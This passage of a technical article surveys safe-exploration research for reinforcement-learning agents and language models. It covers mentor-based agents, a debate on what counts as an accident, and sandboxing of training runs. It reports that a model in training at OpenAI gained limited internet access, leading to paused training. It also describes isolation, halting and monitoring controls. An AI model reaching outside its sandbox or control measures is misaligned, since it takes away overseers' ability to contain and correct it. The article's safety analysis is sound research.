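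The theorem also assumes "No Heaven", meaning that in the true environment the agent can't keep its reward close to the maximum forever. Then, for any event, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent will with probability 1 either cause the event or lose the ability to cause it. The agent keeps that ability if some recognizable situation keeps recurring in which a fixed plan would cause the event with at least some minimum probability.

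Suppose the event is the agent's own destruction. The agent then either destroys itself or becomes unable to, a state Cohen and colleagues call being incapacitated. They point out that even a pen gives a person the means of self-destruction, so an agent without any such means has lost much of its power to act.

The proof has four steps:

1. Suppose the agent carries out some plan, such as driving into the crater, only a limited number of times, say five, although the opportunity keeps coming up.
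2. Imagine a second world that matches the true one until the plan's sixth use and pays the maximum reward forever after that. A computer could simulate this world, so the agent's guarantee has to cover it.
3. The agent never makes the sixth attempt, so it sees the same things in both worlds and acts the same way. In the second world it keeps passing up a plan worth 1, while by the No Heaven assumption its own value stays below 1. The gap never closes, which contradicts the guarantee.
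4. The agent must therefore repeat every such plan without end. If each attempt has at least a probability $\varepsilon$ of destroying it, its chance of surviving $n$ attempts is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^n$, which goes to zero.

One of the three researchers wondered as a child whether jumping from high enough would let him fly. He never tested it, and it bothered him that he might be missing out all his life. An asymptotically optimal agent would have to test such a plan, even if it didn't look promising.

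### Narrower tasks

The rules of the imagined world in the second step change after the sixth attempt. If the designers know that the rover's moves always have the same result, they can exclude such worlds, and the proof no longer works. R-max relies on such an assumption, but it still makes the first attempt. A narrower class of environments protects the rover only if it also excludes worlds where the crater holds something valuable.

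The theorem implies no danger for a chess program. No legal move can destroy the program, so it never had the ability to destroy itself and cannot lose it. Cohen and colleagues agree that "incapacitated" would be the wrong word for such a program.

An agent can also avoid the theorem by giving up the guarantee. In one of their examples, one action always pays 0.5. The other pays 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, but there is a 50% chance that it will never pay. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the second action once at the start is worth

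$$0.25 \times 1 + 0.75 \times 0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.5875$$

because there is a 25% chance that it pays from the first step. This beats the 0.5 from never trying. If the agent tries at step 100 and gets nothing, the chance that the action will never pay rises to 102 in 103. Another attempt is then worth at most 0.455, so an agent that maximizes expected reward stops exploring. It will miss out if the action starts paying at step 101, but Cohen and colleagues consider stopping reasonable. Such an agent isn't necessarily safe, since its prior beliefs decide whether it avoids a trap or walks into one.

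Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor. Mentee defers to the mentor more often when it expects to learn more from what follows. They prove that in the limit it performs at least as well as the mentor and almost never defers. The mentor has to avoid dangerous actions but doesn't have to recognize them. Avoiding them is easier than recognizing them in a complicated environment, where a person may never happen to take a disastrous sequence of actions but may also fail to foresee the disaster.

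### An adviser who avoids traps

Kosoy had already proved a regret bound for an agent of this kind in a smaller class of tasks. In delegative reinforcement learning, the agent can pass any decision to an adviser, then observe what the adviser does and what happens next. The adviser need not be good at the task, but in every state it must avoid actions that destroy long-run value and must take a long-run optimal action with probability greater than some $\epsilon$.

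The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each describing the environment and how the adviser behaves in it. It picks one at random according to its current beliefs, follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a while, and then picks again. It drops any hypothesis that becomes too improbable. Before each action, it checks whether the adviser might take that action under every remaining hypothesis. If so, the action is safe under all of them, and the agent takes it. Otherwise, it delegates to the adviser.

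In the two-door example, the agent's list contains two possible worlds. Each door is fatal in one of them, so the agent delegates to the adviser. The adviser may wait outside for a while, but if it takes the good door with a probability of more than 10% each time, the agent delegates fewer than ten times on average. Once the adviser takes that door, the agent can rule out the world in which it is fatal. An agent that could only observe rewards would have to choose a door without knowing which one was fatal.

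With a discount factor of $\gamma$, the agent looks about $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps ahead. Over that horizon,

$$\text{lost reward} \sim (1-\gamma)^{-3/4} \qquad \text{delegations} \sim (1-\gamma)^{-1/4}$$

For a horizon of 10,000 steps, that suggests ten delegations and a loss of about 10% of the reward. For 100 million steps, it suggests 100 delegations and a loss of 1%. The constants make the actual guarantee much weaker. The bound on lost reward also grows at least as fast as $N^{3/2}$, where $N$ is the number of hypotheses, so having 100 hypotheses multiplies the bound by at least 1,000. Even if the constant that Kosoy leaves unspecified is only 1, the bound then guarantees nothing until the horizon passes a trillion steps.

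The designers must also fix the horizon in advance, and the true environment must be on the list. Under these conditions, the agent can eventually perform far better than its adviser, because it needs the adviser only to show which actions are safe and, occasionally, which is best.

### Asking in unfamiliar situations

A list of hypotheses is hard to write for a surgical robot. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) replace the list with a measure of how similar two situations are. The agent's payoff at each step is its probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, so its overall chance of avoiding catastrophe is the product of the payoffs. The agent never sees these probabilities and learns only by asking a mentor what to do.

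Even a mentor and a similarity measure do not guarantee safety. Plaut and colleagues construct a task in which each situation is a number between 0 and 1. They divide that range into many small sections, each with its own right action, so advice about one section doesn't help with the others. Suppose there are 10,000 sections, a million steps and 1,000 questions. The agent has to guess on at least 900,000 steps, and it is wrong about half the time. With $L = 1$, a wrong guess carries an average risk of only 0.0025%, but the agent's chance of surviving 450,000 of them is about 1 in 77,000, while the mentor would certainly have survived. Plaut and colleagues prove that for any agent whose share of steps spent asking shrinks toward zero as the number of steps grows, some task of this kind makes catastrophe almost certain.

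They therefore add two assumptions. The mentor's policy must come from a known class that is simple enough for an ordinary algorithm to learn when mistakes are harmless. It must also satisfy what they call local generalization,

$$\left| \mu(x, \pi^m(x)) - \mu(x, \pi^m(x')) \right| \le L\, \lVert x - x' \rVert$$

where $\mu$ is the probability of avoiding catastrophe and $\pi^m$ is the mentor's policy. In words, the mentor's advice for situation $x'$ is nearly as safe in a similar situation $x$.

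The algorithm predicts what the mentor would do, then finds the nearest situation in which the mentor recommended that action. If that situation is close enough to the current one, the agent acts. Otherwise, it asks the mentor for help. The predictions keep mistakes rare, and the distance check limits the harm from each one. As the planned run gets longer, the total added risk of catastrophe therefore falls towards zero, as does the share of steps on which the agent asks for help.

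The 2025 paper extends this to MDPs with infinitely many states, traps and no resets. It compares the agent's total reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same start, so an agent that takes the wrong door is charged for every later step. If $n$ is the number of dimensions in the description of a state, both regret and the number of questions grow roughly as

$$T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}}$$

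The table shows the share of steps with a question that this implies, before constants.

| Dimensions | Over a million steps | Over a billion steps |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 3% |
| 10 | 53% | 39% |
| 100 | 93% | 90% |

Plaut and colleagues concede that the bounds are "only barely sublinear" in high dimensions and that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. A rover that navigates by two coordinates could manage without help fairly soon, while one that navigates by camera would ask for help almost constantly. The researchers suggest that recorded examples could considerably reduce the number of questions.

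The distance check works at the crater's edge. For a million steps on a two-dimensional map, the threshold is 0.01 in whatever unit measures distance. If that unit is one cell, the rover doesn't apply advice to drive south from the cell behind the edge to the edge itself, and asks again. But the check relies on perfect distances. A camera image of firm ground may look almost identical to one of loose ground about to give way, and reliable detection of unfamiliar inputs is still an open problem. Kosoy's agent can learn to outperform its mentor, but the rover never does, because the mentor's advice is the only feedback it uses.

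The latest proposal, *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026), makes an agent wary of novelty by having it believe that its rewards, which actually lie between 0 and 1, could fall to $-L$. After a long run of good rewards, the agent sees little possible gain from a new scheme compared with the possible loss. A mentor takes over whenever the value of the agent's best plan falls to −1 or below. With $L = 99$ and rewards otherwise at the maximum, this happens when even the best plan carries at least a 2% chance of lasting disaster.

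The agent also hands control to a mentor at random, with probability $t^{-1/3}$ at step $t$, so that it can learn from its mentors. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that on almost all steps the agent eventually does about as well as its best mentor would from the same situation. They also prove that no sufficiently simple kind of event happens for the first time while the agent is in control. For example, if "the front wheels are over the edge" is simple enough, the agent won't drive there unless a mentor has done so first. The guarantee doesn't cover more complicated disasters or anything a mentor has done even once.

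Random handovers to mentors become rare very slowly. Each lasts $\ln t / (6(1-\gamma))$ steps, which at $\gamma = 0.99$ is about 230 steps by the millionth step. At that point the agent acts for about 100 steps between handovers, so mentors are still in control about 70% of the time. At a billion steps, they are in control about a quarter of the time. The agent is also an idealization that no computer could run exactly.

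### Whose mistake is an accident?

All these agents need someone who can tell a safe outcome from a catastrophe. In 2020, AI safety researchers Evan Hubinger and Rohin Shah debated online whether safe exploration should be defined as avoiding accidents.

They used a distinction between across-episode and within-episode exploration, which Hubinger credits to Shah. Across-episode exploration gathers data during training so that the policy can improve later, for example when a random number sends the rover down a new route. Within-episode exploration is part of the policy itself. A trained rover might look around a new site before choosing a route, because looking helps it on that trip.

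In *Exploring Safe Exploration*, Hubinger (2020) objects that "accidental mistake" has no clear meaning. If it means any failure the engineer didn't intend, it covers most of AI safety. If it means something the trained system didn't intend, this assumes the system has its own goals, and helping it achieve them makes it more capable but not safer. If it means whatever the training objective scores badly, it includes every failure to cope with new situations. Hubinger would define the field of safe exploration as improving across-episode exploration, which includes asking what the exploration is for.

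This matters more as agents become better at exploring. Suppose the rock samples in training always lay beside a radio beacon, and the rover learned to head for the beacon. At a new site, it may explore skillfully, find a safe route to the beacon and never break a constraint, but it has no reason to check whether the designers wanted the beacon or the samples. In Hubinger's view, an agent with a goal will by default explore only as far as that serves its current goal, so designers need some other way to make it gather the evidence that would correct the goal.

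Shah replied that he had been reporting how machine learning researchers use the term, and that a second meaning would cause confusion. He agreed that the definition doesn't suit powerful AI systems, because it takes the viewpoint of an engineer outside the system, but he thought that viewpoint was an advantage for current systems. An engineer who wants to train a self-driving car without any collisions knows what a collision is, and can use that knowledge to guide training through human overseers or a shield. Shah also asked for a case that would count as improving across-episode exploration but not as preventing accidental mistakes, or the reverse. Hubinger didn't offer one, because he doubted that preventing accidental mistakes was a well-defined idea.

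Shah's usage fits the methods that limit a rover's trials, since a fall damages the rover whatever its goal. Hubinger's beacon-seeking agent is a different problem, and counting falls would not reveal it. Shah and Hubinger disagreed less than it first seemed, because Hubinger accepted the correction of Shah's meaning and reworded the post.

Aray, a commenter who had worked on Safety Gym, expected the distinction between the two kinds of exploration to fade as agents stopped learning in separate episodes. Aray also expected the distinction between accidents and ordinary drawbacks, such as extra wear from a robot arm's motions, to become less clear. Current methods, Aray joked, learn not to run into a wall by running into it millions of times, so for now anything that speeds up learning probably also prevents harm. Later, designers might have to let an agent learn its task more slowly so that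 it learns about danger faster.

Another commenter proposed dropping the special term and looking for algorithms with low regret, which would have to be safe wherever a catastrophe outweighs everything else. In the two-door example, however, no algorithm has low regret until somebody tells the agent which door to take.

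## Limits on what language-model agents try, from 2020

An agent can get some of the help it needs to explore safely from a language model, a program trained to predict text, rather than from a mentor. People have written a great deal about what they do in all kinds of situations, and a language model can use that record to make suggestions before the agent's first trial. From 2020, researchers used language models to narrow the choices of other learners. Later, language models became reinforcement-learning agents themselves and needed limits on their own exploration.

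### A short list of commands

The text game Zork recognizes 697 words, which allows more than 200 billion four-word commands. Zahavy and colleagues' agent learned which commands to drop from a fixed list. Yao, Rao and colleagues (2020) used a language model to generate the list in *Keep CALM and Explore*. They further trained GPT-2, an early model, on 426 transcripts of people playing text games. The resulting model, CALM, reads the latest events in a game and proposes 30 commands. A separate learner estimates the long-run value of each command and usually picks one of the better ones.

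Yao and colleagues tested this on 28 games that were not in the transcripts. After a million steps of training, the learner averaged 9.4% of the maximum score, compared with 5.6% for a program with handwritten rules. An agent that picked at random from CALM's list scored only 1.8%, so the list alone did not account for the learner's score. Two other learners, which used the game software to identify commands that would have an effect, averaged 10.8% and 13.0%, but CALM's learner beat both in eight games. Yao and colleagues suggest that CALM leaves out commands that have an effect but that no person would bother with, such as throwing an egg at a sword.

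The average score rose from 5.6% with a list of ten commands to between 9.2% and 9.6% with lists of 20, 30 or 40. Even the list of 30 contained only about 40% of the commands that would have had an effect, so the learner never tried most of them. To find out whether this limited its score, Yao and colleagues looked at the best scores it had reached at any time during training. These averaged 14.7%, so the learner often failed to repeat its own successes. The learner was therefore one bottleneck, but the best scores don't measure what the missing commands would have earned.

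CALM makes learning faster, but it was not designed to make it safer. It imitates people playing text games, who could take risks because they could save their position and restore it after a fatal move. Yao and colleagues removed the save and restore commands from the transcripts used to train CALM.

### Useful and possible

A robot needs to know whether an action is possible as well as whether it makes sense. A language model may suggest a vacuum cleaner for a spilled drink when there is no vacuum cleaner in the room. Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, dealt with this in a system called SayCan. Their robot has a fixed list of skills, each with a short description such as "find a sponge", and it chooses the skill

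$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi} \; p(c_\pi \mid s, \ell_\pi)\; p(\ell_\pi \mid i)$$

The first factor is the probability $p(c_\pi)$ that the robot completes the skill from its current state $s$, which is a numerical affordance. The robot learns this probability by reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, so the expected reward is the chance of success. The second factor, which comes from the language model, is the probability that the skill described by $\ell_\pi$ is a useful next step for instruction $i$.

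Suppose somebody has spilled a drink and there is no sponge in view. With invented numbers, the choice might look like this:

| Skill | Useful | Likely to succeed | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the sponge | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Find a sponge | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| Find an apple | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.009 |

The robot looks for a sponge. Once it finds one, it has a better chance of picking it up, and the language model scores the skills again with the finished step added to its input.

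Given 101 instructions in a mock kitchen, SayCan chose a correct sequence of skills for 84%, and the robot carried out 74%. Without estimates of whether each skill would succeed, the language model chose correctly for 67%, so the estimates cut planning failures by about half. They helped most when the right plan depended on what the robot had already done, raising the share of correct plans from 18% to 64%. In a real kitchen, SayCan chose correctly for 81% of instructions, and the robot carried out 60%.

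About two thirds of the errors came from the language model. It had trouble with negation, as in a request for a snack that isn't an apple. This weakness matters for safety because many safety instructions tell a robot what not to do. The model did better when it wrote an explanation before choosing.

SayCan restricts what a robot does with skills it has already learned, mostly from demonstrations and simulation, so it limits exploration only indirectly. Its formula has no term for harm, so it would send the rover into the crater for the 500-point sample. Later work, such as *LLM-Guided Task- and Affordance-Level Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, applied language models to exploration itself.

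### Staying close to a reference model

When the language model is the agent, the state is the text so far and each action adds a token (a word or part of one). Reinforcement learning starts from a trained model that already gives most of its probability to readable text, rather than from random tokens, which would produce gibberish. As *Deep Reinforcement Learning* explains, the reward can come from a second model trained on human preferences, or from an automatic check of a mathematical answer or a program.

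Developers often subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually a copy of the model from before this training:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the response and $r$ is its reward. The second expectation, called the KL divergence, is zero when the two models behave identically and grows as the new one favors responses that the reference model would rarely give. The number $\beta$ sets the price. The policy that maximizes this sum is

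$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

If correct answers earn 1 and wrong ones 0, the odds of a correct answer rise by a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$, which is about 148 at $\beta = 0.2$. A correct answer that the reference model produces once in 1,000 attempts then appears in about 13% of responses, but one that it produces once in a million attempts appears only about once in 6,700. The penalty doesn't forbid anything the reference model might do, but it discourages behavior that the reference model rarely produces.

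Even without the optional penalty, the model is limited because it learns only from responses it has produced. If it makes 16 attempts at a problem per round and succeeds once in a million attempts, its first success will take 62,500 rounds on average. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that the problems the model could learn the most from therefore provide no signal.

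The penalty offers some protection when the reward comes from a preference model, since such a model is least reliable on responses unlike those it was trained on. The reference model resembles a baseline policy in this respect, but nobody has to show that it is safe. If a harmful shortcut earns the reward, the same formula raises its frequency from one in 1,000 to 13%. The penalty is also averaged over responses, so rare disasters add little to it. If the reference model would take some disastrous action once in a million responses and the new model takes it once in 100, the penalty at $\beta = 0.2$ is only about 0.016 points.

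### Does training go beyond the original model?

If a model can learn only from what it already produces, training might only make its existing solutions more frequent. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* using pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of $k$ attempts is correct.

Which model does better can depend on $k$, the number of attempts at each problem. For example, a model might solve one problem in 5% of attempts and another in 2% before training, then 50% and 0% after. With one attempt at each problem, the trained model's average success rate is 25%, compared with 3.5% for the original. With 128 attempts at each, the original model will probably solve both problems, while the trained model will never solve the second.

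Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models solved more problems with a single attempt, but in mathematics the original models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On one benchmark, an original model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems than its trained version at $k = 128$. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this. Among the hardest school-level problems that the original model solved, 24 of 25 had at least one response with correct reasoning, compared with 23 of 25 for the trained model. Learning from a stronger model's responses did extend the range of problems a model could solve, presumably because it introduced solutions from outside the model.

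In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained a model with four billion parameters, raising its single-attempt success rate on 120 competition problems from 10.00% to 19.32%. They then had the original model write the answers, but used the trained model's token wherever the two models' most likely next tokens differed. This affected about 4% of tokens and recovered 90.5% of the gain. Making the original model's most likely responses even more probable recovered none of it. Training had therefore changed a few decisions in a way that strengthening the original model's existing tendencies did not. But it had also narrowed the range of answers, since with 256 attempts the combined models solved 67.5% of the problems and the trained model alone solved 61.4%.

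*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that training can produce new solutions by making the model better at the separate steps. Suppose a solution has five steps and the original model gets each one right 10% of the time. It will find the whole solution once in 100,000 attempts on average, so a test with 256 attempts will almost certainly miss it. If the model practises the steps on easier problems until it gets each one right 80% of the time, it will find the whole solution in about 33% of attempts. The curriculum paper similarly argues that some outside structure can help a model solve problems it would not learn to solve from reward alone.

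The two sides disagree partly about what counts as new. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random tokens would produce a correct solution given enough attempts, so a model's range has to mean what it can find in a practical number of attempts. By that standard, training that joins familiar steps into a long solution extends the range, even if the model could already do every step. Plain training on fixed problems often seems to narrow it. These experiments used fairly small models, and they don't settle what much larger training runs can find.

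Yue and colleagues suggest longer interaction with an environment as one way to overcome the limit. An agent that runs programs and reads the results gets information it couldn't have produced by itself. But it also acts on real computers, where a bad trial can do damage.

### Closing off the training environment

Developers limit what a language-model agent can try by choosing which tools it may use, running its programs on isolated test systems, and disconnecting those systems from the internet. These restrictions apply whatever the reward is, and they don't require developers to predict which actions would be harmful. However, developers do have to know every way the agent could get out of the test system.

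OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, 2026, after a model in training gained limited internet access. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time* that it was the second such pause in three months. During the earlier pause, OpenAI had also stopped research in which models could run code or go online, and TechSpot reported that some of it resumed under tighter controls. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026.

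A summary in Japanese, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), lists OpenAI's reasons for being strictest at the research stage: the models haven't finished their safety training, some experiments are larger than anything the public uses, and training involves huge numbers of actions that nobody checks individually. OpenAI can now stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. If 10,000 agents each took one action a second, they could still take 350,000 actions in that time, so a fast halt limits how large an accident gets but doesn't prevent it from starting.

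OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) proposes requiring developers to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement-learning run before continuing it. The British government's AI Security Institute writes in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that risks now emerge during development itself. Both apply to language models the old complaint about judging an agent only by its final policy.

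### What each limit assumes

| Limit | Main purpose | What the designers need |
|---|---|---|
| CALM's list of commands | Faster learning | Records of people doing similar tasks |
| SayCan's product | Plans the robot can carry out | Trained skills and good estimates of when they succeed |
| Reference-model penalty | Stable learning, with some protection against a faulty reward | A reference model whose usual behavior is acceptable |
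| Permitted tools | Safety | Knowledge of what each tool can do |
| Isolated systems without live internet | Safety | Knowledge of every connection to the outside |

Only the last two can rule out a kind of harm regardless of how much reward it would bring. They also hinder learning, because an agent without internet access has to practise on stored pages or simulated websites, which may differ from the real ones.

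Isolation protects the world from an agent's trials but doesn't necessarily teach the agent to be careful. A rover that trains in a fenced yard can't fall into a crater there, but it may drive into one after it leaves. The same problem arises when OpenAI's staff start using a new model at work, because the model can then reach the internet, internal messages and the company's source code. OpenAI tests the model's behavior before allowing this, and afterwards relies less on isolation and more on the model's training, automatic filters and monitoring.
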